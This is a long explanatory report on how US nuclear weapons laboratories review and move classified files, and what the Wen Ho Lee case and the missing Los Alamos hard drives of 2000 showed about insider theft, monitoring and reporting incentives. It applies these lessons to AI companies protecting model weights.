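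Derivative classifiers review the files. They are employees trained to apply the government's written classification guides in their own field. They can confirm that a file is unclassified, but a separate official has to declassify one that contains classified information. Reviewers need to know the field because a fact that is harmless in connection with one technology may be classified in connection with another, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started with Classified* explains. Livermore therefore assigns each user a pool of reviewers who understand the user's work. Only those reviewers can approve the user's files, and a second reviewer has to confirm the decision, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

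Reviewers also have to consider what a file reveals when combined with other information. Sandia National Laboratories' *SEC301*, a training course for staff with Q clearances, warns that unclassified facts can become classified when they appear together. Downshift, Sandia's usual process for moving unclassified information off its main classified network, requires a derivative classifier and an authorised transfer point. When staff prepare a disk or drive at a lower classification than the system it came from, the transfer point ensures that no extra data is on it.

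The process fails if the reviewer has no authority to approve a file. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* describes an anonymous complaint that a Los Alamos employee had posed as a derivative classifier for more than a year. The Inspector General responded with four recommendations for keeping unauthorised people out of this work. Livermore's software helps prevent this by ending a reviewer's access to the pool's files when their appointment expires.

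Review can also discourage people from asking questions. Diana Hollis, whose team handles classification at Los Alamos, told the laboratory that her staff had worked to convince employees that "we're not the police". She wants researchers to come early, while there is still time to find a way to describe the work without revealing the secret parts.

### Why large binary files are hard to review

Livermore's standard outward service accepts only text files, and reviewers must reject anything else. Images and films go through a separate process with specially designated reviewers. A reader can see nearly everything in a text file, whereas the program that opens a binary file may not display all of its contents. For example, a document can contain earlier edits or a picture behind another picture. Electronic Design describes transfers from classified systems in which software looks for such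 hidden material and checks that a file's format matches its name before an expert reads it.

Large files are also hard to review. Someone reading 3,000 characters a minute without a break would need more than 600 years to read a terabyte of text. Reviewers could sample a large table of simulation results, but a sample might miss the one column that identified a material. Model weights are even harder to review, because a person can't tell from reading the numbers what information they encode.

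Error logs are a common intermediate case. They are text, but a long log may include file names, memory contents or fragments of input. The staff who run Livermore's machines expect a system administrator who understands the data and is also a derivative classifier to review the log before the routine check.

### A plot and an evaluation result

Suppose a weapons researcher wants to publish a plot that shows how an unclassified test problem runs on a classified machine. The image itself would need Livermore's separate process for pictures. If the plot has only a few dozen points, the researcher can submit the numbers as a text table and redraw the plot outside. The review of the table has these steps:

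1. The researcher puts the table in the TO folder on the classified tape server, then tells a reviewer in the assigned pool.
2. The reviewer moves it to an area that the researcher can't reach, so nobody can alter it during the review.
3. The reviewer opens a copy in a text editor and checks the labels, units and values against the classification guides. A temperature range might be harmless by itself but revealing beside the name of a material.
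4. A second reviewer reads the table. If both agree that it is unclassified, the first marks it as passed. A file that fails is deleted, and the system overwrites the space it occupied.
5. Staff carry the approved file to the unclassified side on tape, which takes an hour or two, and the researcher collects it there.

The researcher still can't publish the plot, because moving a file to the unclassified network and releasing it to the public require separate approvals. Sandia also requires a formal review of anything intended for a public audience. The transfer itself is quick, and most of the delay depends on how soon reviewers are free. The time lost to such procedures became a serious grievance at Los Alamos after its 2004 shutdown.

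An AI company could release an evaluation result in much the same way. It would first have to write its own classification guide, since no government guide covers its secrets. An engineer would then run the tests inside the isolated system and produce a short table of scores. One reviewer would check that the table revealed nothing about the training method or an unannounced ability, and another would confirm the first reviewer's decision. Full transcripts of the model's answers would take much longer to review than scores, and some might need to stay inside.

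Reviewing every result would be expensive if researchers worked outside the boundary. If 200 researchers each requested ten small tables a day, and two reviewers each spent five minutes on every table, an AI company would need more than 40 full-time reviewers. The laboratories avoid this because weapons researchers read most of their results on classified computers. An AI company would probably also have to put its researchers' screens inside the boundary and review only what had to leave.

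### The networks between the sites

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a classified network called DisCom connects the three laboratories, and each laboratory has a cluster for transfers. Los Alamos still identifies its networks by colour, as it did in the 1990s, and a Livermore user with the right account can log in to machines on the classified red network at Los Alamos. A classified file that moves between the sites never enters an unclassified network, so it does not need the outward review.

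Large transfers over these connections are expensive. *HPC Infrastructure Security* (Martinez, Connor and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Los Alamos user who runs a code at another laboratory and wants to bring home more than 100 terabytes of sensitive data in days rather than weeks. A three-day transfer would require a link that carries about 3 gigabits per second. The laboratories need a dedicated fibre with an encryption device at each end, and enough disk space at the destination to hold the data before it goes to tape. This infrastructure costs more than $1 million a year.

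Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says the new classified computing hub there, the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, should speed up design work between the laboratories and the factories that make weapon parts. NNSA chose Sandia to design and run the Secret Cloud Network, which would provide email and collaboration tools to everyone on the classified network. The Secret Cloud Network was still being designed when Sandia's *Information & Security Engineering* described it. Sandia's own classified network is a separate system that is also abbreviated SCN.

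Livermore has another classified network, called iSNSI, but does not allow transfers from it to the Secure Computing Facility.

Sharing software between laboratories can be slow even when the work is unclassified. Sandia staff who wanted to use Hydra, a Livermore physics code, had to build and test the libraries it needed without seeing its source code. Lawson, Beckwith and Heer (2022) report in *Supporting Hydra at SNL* that they synchronised the two laboratories' repositories by hand because each login required two-factor authentication. They agreed on software versions by email.

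An AI company with isolated clusters in two states could join them with encrypted links and treat them as one protected network. It would then have to protect both sites to the same standard, because a thief at the weaker site might be able to reach files stored at the other.

### Releasing a finished model

A weapons laboratory never has to release its central secret to the public or to an unclassified network. It can use a classified report to tell the government whether a warhead will work. Factories need detailed designs to make the parts, but they are also inside the classified system, so the laboratory can send files to them and to other protected sites without declassifying them. Laboratories can also publish unclassified physics without releasing the weapons codes or input decks.

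A company that sells access to a model has to copy the weights to the machines that serve customers. Classification review would not help, because the weights are the secret and a reviewer could not remove the sensitive part and still leave a working model. The company has to decide who may authorise the copy, where it may go and how well the destination protects it.

The release might begin with approval from two executives who do not report to each other. Engineers would record a checksum of the weights and encrypt the file so that only the chosen serving machines could decrypt it. They would then send it over a dedicated link or carry it on a drive. Staff at the destination would check that the file was complete, load it and destroy any drive used. The company would have to repeat this for each new version and each data centre, and keep a record of every copy. A few customers may want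 the weights on their own isolated machines, as Los Alamos did when OpenAI delivered a model there, but most will use the company's servers over the internet.

The size of the weights gives the company one advantage over the laboratories. An input deck may be small enough to fit among ordinary research results, but a terabyte of weights is not. An everyday outward channel limited to 100 megabytes a day would take about 27 years to carry a complete copy. The release channel can't be limited this way, so the company would have to keep it separate and open it only for an approved release.

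## Wen Ho Lee: weapons codes copied to an open network, 1993 to 1999

In 1993 and 1994, Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos, moved a large collection of secret files to an open part of the laboratory's network, where they stayed until early 1999. In the early 1990s, a single user there could decide to move a file off the classified network, whereas Livermore now requires two reviewers to approve it. Monitoring software at Los Alamos flagged Lee in 1993 and again in 1997, but the FBI did not learn of either alert until after he had lost his job.

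Lee came to the United States from Taiwan, became a citizen in 1974 and joined Los Alamos in 1978. He held a Q clearance and worked in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons. Much of the public detail comes from the 1999 indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico and from the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). The indictment is the prosecutors' version of events, but the basic facts were not disputed for long. According to the government's *Statement for the Record*, Lee's lawyers first denied that he had made any tapes, then admitted the transfers but denied that he had a criminal purpose.

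### Four partitions and one file store

Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues reported in *NADIR* (1992) that the Los Alamos network served nearly 4,000 users and included six large supercomputers. The laboratory divided the network into four colour-coded partitions, each with its own computers. People without a clearance could use the Open partition (green). The Administrative partition was blue and the National Security partition was yellow. Only people with Q clearances could use the Secure partition (red), which handled both classified and unclassified work.

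Shared machines connected the partitions and used software to block forbidden requests, so there was no air gap between them. Until 1995 all four partitions used a single archive, the Common File System. A user on a red computer could open green files in the archive, but a user on a green computer could not open red ones. The open network was also connected to the internet.

The reason for the sharing was that weapons scientists often needed unclassified data on the classified machines and a way to return unclassified results to the open side. Under the procedure described in the indictment, the user had to work from a red computer, check that a file contained nothing classified, and mark it as unclassified before sending it to the green partition. A separate computer confirmed the user's identity and recorded the move, but no second person had to read the file.

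The rule made some sense, because the person who makes a file usually knows best what it contains. It would catch honest mistakes by careful users, but it did not protect against a user who deliberately marked a secret file as unclassified.

### What Lee copied

Lee gathered the files into 19 archives. Prosecutors said that fifteen were Secret and four were Confidential. The archives held source code for designing both stages of a thermonuclear weapon, input decks for particular devices, and the physics data that the codes needed. One contained a version of a design code that ran on an ordinary Sun workstation, so a thief could have used it without a supercomputer, although it lacked some of the physics in the supercomputer version. AI developers create a similar risk when they compress a model to run on fewer chips, because the smaller copy may be easier to steal and use.

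Lee usually assembled a collection on the red side, marked it as unclassified and moved it to one of his green directories. He then deleted the mislabelled copy from the red side. According to the *Statement for the Record*, he also removed classification markings from documents and had to override default settings meant to prevent accidental transfers. The downloading took nearly 40 hours spread over 70 days.

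Lee copied most of the collections from the open network to portable tapes that held 150 megabytes each. The material came to about 806 megabytes. He used the computer of a colleague outside X Division for at least some of this work.

In 1995 the laboratory split the shared archive into an open system and a secure system on separate networks, which should have made Lee's original route harder to use. But in the mid-1990s, according to the Senate subcommittee, computer managers also put a tape drive on his classified computer. This gave him an easier way to carry files out by hand, and in 1997 he used it to copy a current weapons design code straight to tape. He was by then the main suspect in an FBI espionage investigation.

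Lee's collection was 806 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a one-terabyte model. Such a model would have filled about 6,700 of his tapes, although it would fit on a single drive today. Size protects an AI company's training code and research notes much less, because they could easily be as compact as Lee's files. Even a connection that let out only 100 megabytes a day would leak that much in about eight days.

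### Nine tapes, ten tapes, or more

Accounts of the case give different numbers of tapes depending on which tapes they count. Lee made nine tapes from the open network in 1993 and 1994, and a tenth directly from the classified system in 1997. Seven of the ten, including the 1997 tape, were missing when the grand jury indicted him in December 1999.

Investigators had recovered the other three tapes. According to the Senate subcommittee, they found six tapes in the office Lee used after leaving X Division. One held a classified file and two held classified files that he had deleted, which matches the three recovered tapes in the indictment. The remaining three apparently held nothing classified.

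The number of missing tapes rose again in September 2000, when Lee revealed, just before he was due to plead guilty, that he had made copies. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh then told Congress that at least seven tapes, and "possibly 14 or more", were missing. The higher figure assumes one copy of each missing tape, and nobody outside the investigation can check it.

The number of collections on the first nine tapes also differs slightly between court documents. The government put it at 17 of the 19 in one filing, but the tape-by-tape list in the indictment includes only 16. One of the two probably contains a clerical error, which doesn't affect the seriousness of the case.

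### How NADIR looked for misuse

Los Alamos already had software that looked for this kind of behaviour. Staff had used the Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Reporter, or NADIR, since 1989, according to *Misuse and intrusion detection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (1995). It replaced much of the work of auditors who read samples of the network's logs by hand.

In the version that Hochberg and colleagues describe, NADIR collected logs each day from three machines. One handled logins, another ran the shared archive, and the third recorded attempts to move files to a lower partition. At the end of each week, NADIR summarised the logs in a profile of each user. Each profile had 147 entries, including failed logins, work at night, and the number of files sent to each partition.

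NADIR then compared the profiles with a set of rules, which staff had written after interviewing security auditors and studying the normal behaviour of the network's users. Everyone started the week with a score of zero, and each rule that matched a person's profile added points. For example, an experienced user with an unusually high share of failed logins would gain points. The system printed a weekly list of the most suspicious users, with the highest scores first. Auditors used the list to decide whose logs to examine more closely and whom to interview.

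NADIR's designers had anticipated conduct much like Lee's. They wrote that many file movements into the open partition could indicate an attempt to disclose classified information. The exact rules were classified, so it isn't clear which ones Lee triggered, but a Los Alamos computer official testified that NADIR flagged his heavy downloading in 1993.

Hochberg and colleagues acknowledged that most of the people NADIR flagged were not deliberately breaking the rules, let alone spying. They considered a high rate of false alarms acceptable as long as the list was short enough to review quickly. They also reported that in more than two years they had found no misuse that NADIR should have caught but missed. This was weak evidence, as they partly recognised, because they had few other ways to find misuse. In Lee's case NADIR produced an alert, and the failure came when a person had to act on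 it.

### The cost of checking every alert

The Energy Department later told the Senate that NADIR flagged an average of 180 users a week, which is 4.5 per cent of the 4,000 people on the network. Even if one of the 180 had been a thief every week, a reviewer would have found 179 false alarms for each real one.

At one hour per alert, the reviews would take 180 hours a week, the work of 4.5 full-time employees. The 1992 paper thanks four people for reviewing the weekly reports, and they probably had other duties. A quicker first look would save little time if the serious cases still received proper attention. Spending ten minutes on every alert and then a full working day on each of the most suspicious tenth would take 174 hours.

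A large AI company could easily afford a team of five but might have more trouble keeping it alert, since people who clear innocent colleagues every week soon expect the next one to be innocent. The department also pointed out that NADIR was new in 1993 and that many scientists were transferring data then because the computing system was changing. Lee's transfers would have looked like theirs in a weekly summary. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have had to open Lee's files, or ask someone in X Division to do so, and recognise weapons codes labelled unclassified.

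### Matching alerts with existing suspects

To shorten the list of flagged users, the Senate subcommittee proposed that counterintelligence staff compare it with the list of people already under investigation and look first at anyone on both. The comparison would take minutes, and the FBI could do it without telling the computer staff whom it suspected.

| Year | What Lee copied | NADIR | FBI investigation of Lee | Result of a comparison |
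|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | First collections and tapes | Flagged him | None open | No match |
| 1994 | More collections and tapes | Records missing | Open for part of the year | Possible match |
| 1997 | Design code, direct to tape | Flagged him | Open | Match |

The FBI first investigated Lee in 1982, after a wiretap recorded his call to a former Livermore employee it suspected of spying, and closed the case in 1984. It opened another in 1994, when it learned that he knew a senior Chinese weapons scientist and had allegedly helped Chinese scientists with computer codes. No case was open in 1993, so a comparison that year would have missed him. A comparison in 1994 might have caught him, since the subcommittee thought NADIR would have kept flagging him, but the records from that year have disappeared.

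The comparison would almost certainly have worked in 1997. Investigators could have found the files on the open network about two years before Lee deleted them, and they might have recovered the tapes. This would have helped limit the damage, but the comparison would not have prevented the original transfer, and it would never find a thief whom nobody already suspected.

A better remedy was to review every transfer to a lower partition. Hochberg and colleagues counted only about 200 events a week on the machine that handled these transfers. If every event was a file transfer and two reviewers spent ten minutes each on it, the reviews would have taken about 67 hours a week, or fewer than two full-time employees. This would have taken less than half as much time as spending an hour on every NADIR alert, and someone other than Lee would have seen his first collection in 1993.

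Those readers would still have needed strict rules for bundled files. One of Lee's collections contained 25 files, only three of them classified. A reviewer who opened five at random would have missed all three about half the time. Livermore's text-only rule for outgoing files avoids some of this difficulty.

Investigators also failed to use the legal access they already had. In November 1996 the FBI asked the laboratory's counterintelligence team for access to Lee's computer, and FBI lawyers concluded that the bureau needed a surveillance warrant. But Lee had signed a form in April 1995 consenting to monitoring of the X Division network. The form was missing from his security and personnel files, and the counterintelligence official who handled the request did not know about it until 1999. In August 1997 the Justice Department declined to send the FBI's warrant application to the court,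 a decision that an internal review later found mistaken. An AI company can ask its employees for the same consent, but its leak investigators have to know about it.

### How the files came to light

For most of this time the FBI was investigating how China had obtained information about the W88 warhead. An Energy Department inquiry in 1996 had named Lee and his wife as the most logical suspects. Agents paid little attention to the older allegation about computer codes, though it was much closer to what Lee was doing.

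In August and October 1997, Freeh told the department's leaders that the investigation no longer required Lee to keep his access to secrets, but they let him keep it for another 14 months. On 23 December 1998 the department gave him a polygraph test and suspended his access. The contractor's examiners reported that he had passed, and the FBI nearly closed its case. Other specialists who examined the charts judged the result inconclusive or a failure.

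Lee tried to get back into X Division that evening, and again at 3:31 the next morning. He made almost 20 attempts over the following weeks and sometimes succeeded. He also phoned the help desk, whose staff apparently did not know he was under suspicion, and got his computer account restored. In January and February 1999 he deleted more than 360 files from the open network, including all 19 collections. He called the help desk again to ask why some deleted files still appeared in his directory.

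Lee later told investigators that the tapes had been in his X Division office on the day of the polygraph and that he had since destroyed them. Staff could have collected them that day. The laboratory dismissed him on 8 March 1999, and two weeks later investigators found a printed list of the files in his old office. An FBI agent testified that the system would have permanently overwritten the deleted files within days.

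These mistakes are easier to avoid than the 1993 failure to follow up an alert. An employer that suspends someone over possible theft can immediately secure the person's office and backups and tell the help desk and the guards about the suspension. Los Alamos had a record of Lee's attempts to enter the building, but the FBI did not learn about them until March 2000.

### How valuable were the files?

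At Lee's bail hearing, the government called the files the crown jewels of the weapons programme. Younger's warning about a change in the "global strategic balance" helped persuade the judge to keep Lee in jail. Paul Robinson, who ran Sandia, testified that each code was stored on the tapes with the routines it needed, so a recipient would have needed little extra instruction. Prosecutors argued that an inexperienced country could use the material to design a workable bomb and that an advanced one could look for weaknesses in American warheads.

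The defence found eminent scientists who disagreed, including Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. John Richter, another weapons scientist, testified that the material was 99 per cent unclassified. He later told the Senate that he had meant only the codes, not the data on materials, but still thought the loss would be "marginally harmful, at worst". Lee's lawyers also argued that some codes had flaws and that outsiders would find them hard to use without the manuals, which were not on the tapes.

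A technical expert who helped the FBI in April 1999 gave a more moderate opinion. The expert thought the files would not be enough for a foreign power to build or duplicate American weapons, but would greatly help its programme and save it years of research. This estimate seems the most plausible because it allows for the flaws and missing manuals without treating the files as harmless, and because the expert gave it before the two sides began to argue about bail.

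The two sides also disagreed about how the laboratory had classified the files. When Lee copied them, they were labelled "Protect as Restricted Data", which the department used for large volumes of computer output that nobody could readily sort into classified and unclassified parts. The government later classified the material as Secret or Confidential. Robinson agreed in court that the laboratories could send Secret Restricted Data to one another by registered mail if it was double-wrapped. The defence asked how the nation's most precious secrets could be in a category that allowed this.

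A loose label makes a later accusation harder to prove, even if the file is harmful. An AI company could face the same argument if it gave checkpoints the same label as routine logs and then accused an employee of stealing its most valuable property.

### Backups, convenience or something worse

Lee's side described the tapes as backups and the open network as a more convenient place to work. Scientists do make private copies of their work, and changes to the Los Alamos computing system in 1993 gave them a reason to worry about losing files. His lawyers said the codes were related to his job.

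Some evidence fits this explanation badly. Lee could have backed up secret work without putting it on an open network under a false label, and prosecutors said that his job did not require him to move these files there. He also deleted them as soon as he knew he was under suspicion, though an innocent but frightened employee might have done the same, since he had clearly broken the rules. Investigators found letters seeking jobs abroad among his computer files, which suggested that he might have wanted the codes to help his career. The FBI's lead agent later admitted to overstating the evidence that Lee had sent such letters.

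Nobody has publicly established Lee's motive. The security failure was the same whatever it was, because the rule that let an employee make a convenient backup would also have let a spy copy the files. A laboratory or company that wants to stop private copying should provide a reliable backup system inside the protected network, so that anyone who still copies files elsewhere has less of an excuse.

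### One guilty plea out of 59 counts

Agents arrested Lee on 10 December 1999 on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. Some of the counts came under a part of the Espionage Act on gathering and keeping defence information. Prosecutors did not charge him under section 794, which bars passing such information to a foreign government, and had told his lawyers in June 1999 that they would not. No public evidence shows that the files reached another country.

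That does not prove they stayed in American hands. The Senate subcommittee argued that even unsophisticated hackers could easily have reached the files on the open network, and it cited more than 300 foreign attacks on the department's unclassified systems between October 1997 and June 1998. That count covers the whole department and does not show that anyone got into Lee's directories, or that doing so would have been easy.

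Lee spent 278 days in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, and wore shackles whenever guards moved him. The government said he might otherwise tell someone where the tapes were. But the subcommittee pointed out that the government had known about the tapes since at least June 1999 and had never sought permission to tap his telephone. The case weakened during 2000. In August Judge James Parker ordered Lee's release on bail, though an appeals court put the order on hold. Parker had also ruled that some classified details were relevant to the defence, so a trial might have required prosecutors to reveal weapons secrets in open court.

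On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information. He received a sentence of time served and agreed to answer questions under oath about the tapes. Reno and Freeh said the government accepted the deal because it offered the best chance of learning what had happened to the tapes. Parker apologised to Lee from the bench, saying that Lee had been "terribly wronged by being held in custody pretrial" and that the executive branch had led the court astray.

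### The dispute over ethnic profiling

Lee's lawyers argued that the government had singled him out because he was ethnically Chinese. Robert Vrooman, the former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said in a sworn statement that investigators had ignored white employees with similar backgrounds and foreign contacts. The lawyers also cited the FBI's application to search Lee's home, which stated that Chinese intelligence "virtually always" targeted ethnic Chinese people living overseas.

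Reno and Freeh denied the charge, and the Senate subcommittee sided with them. It noted that the 1996 inquiry had listed other suspects, some of them white, and that the FBI already had specific reasons to investigate Lee, including his false statements about the 1982 call. It also questioned Vrooman's motives, because the department had disciplined him for leaving Lee's access in place. The subcommittee considered it legitimate to observe that China tries to recruit Chinese Americans, but distinguished this from saying that Chinese Americans are more likely to spy.

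The distinction is real, but it may make little difference to the people under investigation, because either belief can lead agents to look harder at Chinese American employees. A 2001 review by the department's inspector general did not support claims of unfair treatment in the security procedures it examined. The court never settled the question. Parker remarked that the government had reached its deal with Lee shortly before it would have had to give him a large amount of material on the subject.

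If ethnicity influences who is investigated, a system that checks computer alerts against a list of suspects will have the same bias. A rule that a second person must read every outward transfer applies to everyone, which is a considerable advantage for AI companies, where many leading researchers come from China.

### The reforms of 1999

The government began changing its security rules before it charged Lee. In April 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson halted classified computing at all three weapons laboratories while staff reviewed its security. A Nine-Point Plan for computer security followed, and then the Six Further Enhancements. Both were meant to make it harder for an insider to move files from a classified system to an unclassified one. The measures took years to carry out, and some classified computers at Los Alamos still had open ports in 2006.

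In June 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers led by former senator Warren Rudman, published its own review, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The board praised the laboratories' research but found that they had neglected security for decades. It placed much of the blame on the Energy Department, where responsibility was so scattered that orders often had little effect. It doubted that the department could reform itself and recommended moving the weapons programme into a more independent agency.

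Congress also dealt with the poor communication between the FBI and the department. The Counterintelligence Reform Act of 2000 requires the FBI to notify an agency in writing when it opens a full espionage investigation of one of the agency's employees. If the Justice Department rejects the FBI director's request for surveillance, the attorney general must now explain why in writing.

The largest change followed the panel's advice. In October 1999 President Clinton signed a law that created the NNSA, with its own administrator and partial independence from the rest of the Energy Department. The agency began work in March 2000.

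## The missing Los Alamos hard drives of 2000

The computer security reforms of 1999 aimed to stop insiders from moving files off the classified network, but the next serious loss at Los Alamos did not involve a network. In May 2000, while Lee was in jail awaiting trial, staff noticed that two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, were missing from a vault in X Division, where he used to work.

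The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, scientists and engineers on call at all hours to find and disable a terrorist's nuclear device. Because the team might have to work anywhere, it kept its reference data on drives that fitted into laptops. According to *Secrets Not Monitored Since '92* (Hoffman, 2000), the drives held details of American, French, Chinese and Russian weapons, and of simpler bombs that terrorists might build.

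### From the vault to the photocopier

John Browne, the laboratory's director, gave the fullest timeline in his Senate testimony, *Security Issues at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2000). On the evening of 7 May, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, two team members got permission to enter the vault and move the emergency kit somewhere safer. They found two drives missing, replaced them with two backups, locked the vault and took the kit away. They did not tell senior managers.

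The laboratory closed for the fire the next day and began to reopen on 22 May. At least one team member entered the vault that day and again did not tell senior managers. X Division's managers learned of the loss on 31 May and Browne learned of it on 1 June, although the rules required a report within eight hours. Browne told the Energy Department that afternoon.

Staff then searched safes, vaults and offices, and questioned 85 people in about 200 interviews. Browne asked for the FBI's help on 5 June. On 16 June, a laboratory employee found both drives behind a photocopier, outside the vault but still inside X Division's security area. Searchers had already checked the photocopier room more than once. An official told the Los Angeles Times that someone had probably been too frightened by the attention to come forward and had dropped the drives there (*Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind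 Lab Copier*).

### Eleven days or five months

Accounts of the case give very different lengths for the loss because they start counting from different events.

| Starting point | Event | Days until 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | Last formal audit of the drives | about 160 |
| 28 March | FBI's early estimate of when they disappeared | 80 |
| 7 April | Undocumented sighting in the kit | 70 |
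| 7 May | Team members find them missing | 40 |
| 5 June | Laboratory asks the FBI for help | 11 |

Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001) gives the shortest figure, counting from the report to the FBI. That is the length of the FBI's search, so it is misleading as a measure of how long the drives were missing. "Six weeks" is also ambiguous. It can mean the 40 days between the discovery of the loss and the recovery, or the period before anyone noticed the loss, which was also 40 days if the March estimate in Orr's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* is right.

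That estimate conflicts with the sighting on 7 April and a possible one on 27 April. Browne told the Senate that he did not have much confidence in either. The drives were missing for at least 40 days and possibly for more than five months.

### How the FBI inquiry ended

The Associated Press (2000) reported that the investigation first focused on several scientists who could enter the vault freely and had given contradictory answers. The FBI found fingerprints on the drives and sent them to Washington for analysis. In January 2001, after seven months, it closed the case without determining who had moved the drives. According to IT World Canada, it had found no evidence of espionage, intentional wrongdoing or compromised data. Nobody has publicly established how the drives left the vault, where they went or how they ended up behind the photocopier.

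The lack of evidence is reassuring but doesn't rule out a copy, because a careful person can copy a hard drive without changing anything on it. Browne acknowledged to the Senate that someone with access could have taken the drives home and copied them unnoticed.

When the inquiry ended, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson referred the matter to the University of California and his department's Albuquerque office for any disciplinary action. The university had already punished some employees the previous autumn. It dismissed nobody and would not disclose their names or penalties, CBS News reported in *Los Alamos Scientists Disciplined*. Officials told William Broad of the New York Times that the proposed penalties were for the three-week delay in telling the director. The week the FBI closed its case, the university received three-year extensions of its contracts at Los Alamos and Livermore.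 The new terms let the Energy Department withhold some or all of the university's fee for security failures.

### Many rules but no sign-out record

In June 2000 Richardson asked two former members of Congress, Republican Howard Baker and Democrat Lee Hamilton, to find out why the loss had been possible. Their review, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), did not try to identify a culprit, and they avoided interviewing anyone who might have been involved.

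Baker and Hamilton found the department's rules on classified information generally rigorous, but worried that the number of rules made them needlessly confusing and that they changed too often without advice from the people who had to follow them. Some employees could not run programs they needed because these took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, presumably because nobody could leave a classified computer unattended.

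Despite all these rules, nobody had to record who took a drive from the vault. The department had never required sign-out sheets for Secret documents, according to *Information on DOE's Requirements for Protecting and Controlling Classified Documents* (Wells, 2000). Until 1992 it required a unique number for each document and an inventory every three years, but it dropped both rules, partly because contractors had complained about the cost. In a prepared statement to a House subcommittee in July 2000, Browne said that Los Alamos held about 6 million classified items, and that a new list of those containing Secret Restricted Data would cost at least $60 million to create and about $25 million a year to maintain.

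Gene Tucker, the laboratory's deputy security chief, doubted that a sign-out system would have prevented the loss. "This wasn't a patron of a library," he told Hoffman. "This was the librarian." He was right about a determined thief with a clearance, who would not have signed. But an honest colleague in a hurry probably would have, and investigators would then have known whom to ask first. A weekly count would also have narrowed the time of the disappearance to a seven-day period.

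After the loss, Los Alamos put bar codes on about 65,000 portable storage devices, equal to roughly 1 per cent of its classified items. This was a sensible place to start, since one device could hold more than a million pages. Congressman Bart Stupak objected that the codes would let staff count the devices but not show who had them, as his local library could for its books.

Inventories can also resolve a scare quickly. During a check that September, staff discovered that two old floppy disks were missing. They found the disks a day later, attached to a paper report in a nearby secure area.

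### The shared vault and its 26 users

Browne told the Senate that 26 people could enter the vault alone and another 57 could enter with an escort. About half of the 26, including the vault's custodian, were not on the emergency team and had no need to know what was on the drives, according to the House Committee on Commerce's *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000). The laboratory had not changed the combination since 1996, so some people who had since left the list of authorised people might still have been able to get in.

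The emergency team shared the vault with another programme. Baker and Hamilton attributed this to crowded and deteriorating buildings, and recommended separate vaults and access only for people with a clear need. A shared vault makes the need-to-know rule hard to enforce, because anyone with a reason to enter can reach everything inside.

### Who was in charge

Baker and Hamilton asked who was responsible for the team's security and received several answers. Some department officials thought it was the laboratory's management. Laboratory managers thought it was mainly the department, especially since Richardson had appointed a "security czar". The laboratory's security staff believed the team was special and exempt from their normal oversight. The university's contract clearly made the university responsible, but an eminent scientist who had chaired its advisory committee on the laboratories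 said he had no idea of this.

The czar, a retired general, controlled security policy and budgets but did not manage the people who handled the secrets. Baker and Hamilton thought this could not work because it gave one office responsibility without authority. They wanted security to follow the same chain of command as the work, from the head of NNSA down to each employee, with inspectors outside that chain. An AI company could make the same mistake by hiring a head of security who writes the rules but can't stop a research team that ignores them.

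### Fear of punishment and the three-week silence

In May 1999 Richardson had announced a "Zero Tolerance Security Policy", which said no security infraction was acceptable. The Department of Energy's *Richardson Unveils Security Reform Package* (1999) reserved immediate suspension for serious cases, such as reckless breaches that put national security at significant risk. The policy was milder than its name suggested, but employees had also seen prosecutors charge Lee with 59 counts.

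Baker and Hamilton wanted the policy abolished. They argued that managers depend on employees to report their own mistakes, and that people who fear prison will keep quiet. A weakness that nobody reports stays in place for the next careless person or spy. They also warned of damage to morale and research, which became a larger issue after the 2004 shutdown.

Browne said Los Alamos had averaged about 40 security incidents a year, most of them minor and reported by the people involved. He said he would be suspicious if an organisation of 8,000 employees reported only a few. One employee told the reviewers that officials had encouraged more reporting a few years earlier, then started coming after staff when the numbers rose.

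It is less certain that fear caused the silence in May. The reviewers did not question the people who had kept quiet, and they met staff in August, when FBI agents had been in the building for two months. The investigation may have caused some of the fear they observed. The fire accounts for some of the delay before 22 May. Some employees also argued that the drives were not missing until 30 May, when staff established that nobody had taken them to another laboratory for an exercise. Managers rejected this because the eight-hour limit applied as soon as the team noticed that the drives were not in their place. Fear is a plausible explanation for the last nine or ten days of the delay, but so is the hope that the drives would turn up.

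### The case for strict penalties

Without penalties, people under pressure may treat a security rule as optional. Browne had dismissed three employees and suspended four for serious violations since becoming director in 1997. He thought tolerating carelessness was unfair to the thousands of employees who followed the rules. A thief could also exploit leniency by copying a drive and then reporting it as misplaced.

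Research on ordinary workplaces gives this argument only modest support. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, an analysis of 25 studies of compliance with security policies, found a relatively weak link between compliance and rewards or punishments. Employees' own attitudes and beliefs mattered more. Those results may not apply to a spy, who already expects severe punishment if caught and hopes to avoid detection.

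The main problem with zero tolerance is that it can leave no room to punish concealing a loss more heavily than the loss itself. Suppose an employee loses a drive and thinks it has an even chance of turning up before anyone else notices. If the employer dismisses people both for losing a drive and for hiding the loss, silence halves the risk of dismissal. If an honest report leads to a reprimand and concealment leads to dismissal, most people would do better to report at once. The second system can still include severe penalties, but they have to increase with the delay in reporting.

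The government later adopted something close to this for contractors. The Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties* (2005) allow fines of up to $100,000 per violation against the company, not the employee. The department can reduce the fine to zero if the contractor finds, reports and promptly corrects the problem. A contractor that hides a violation can be fined for each day the violation continues, which at the maximum rate would total $2.4 million over 24 days.

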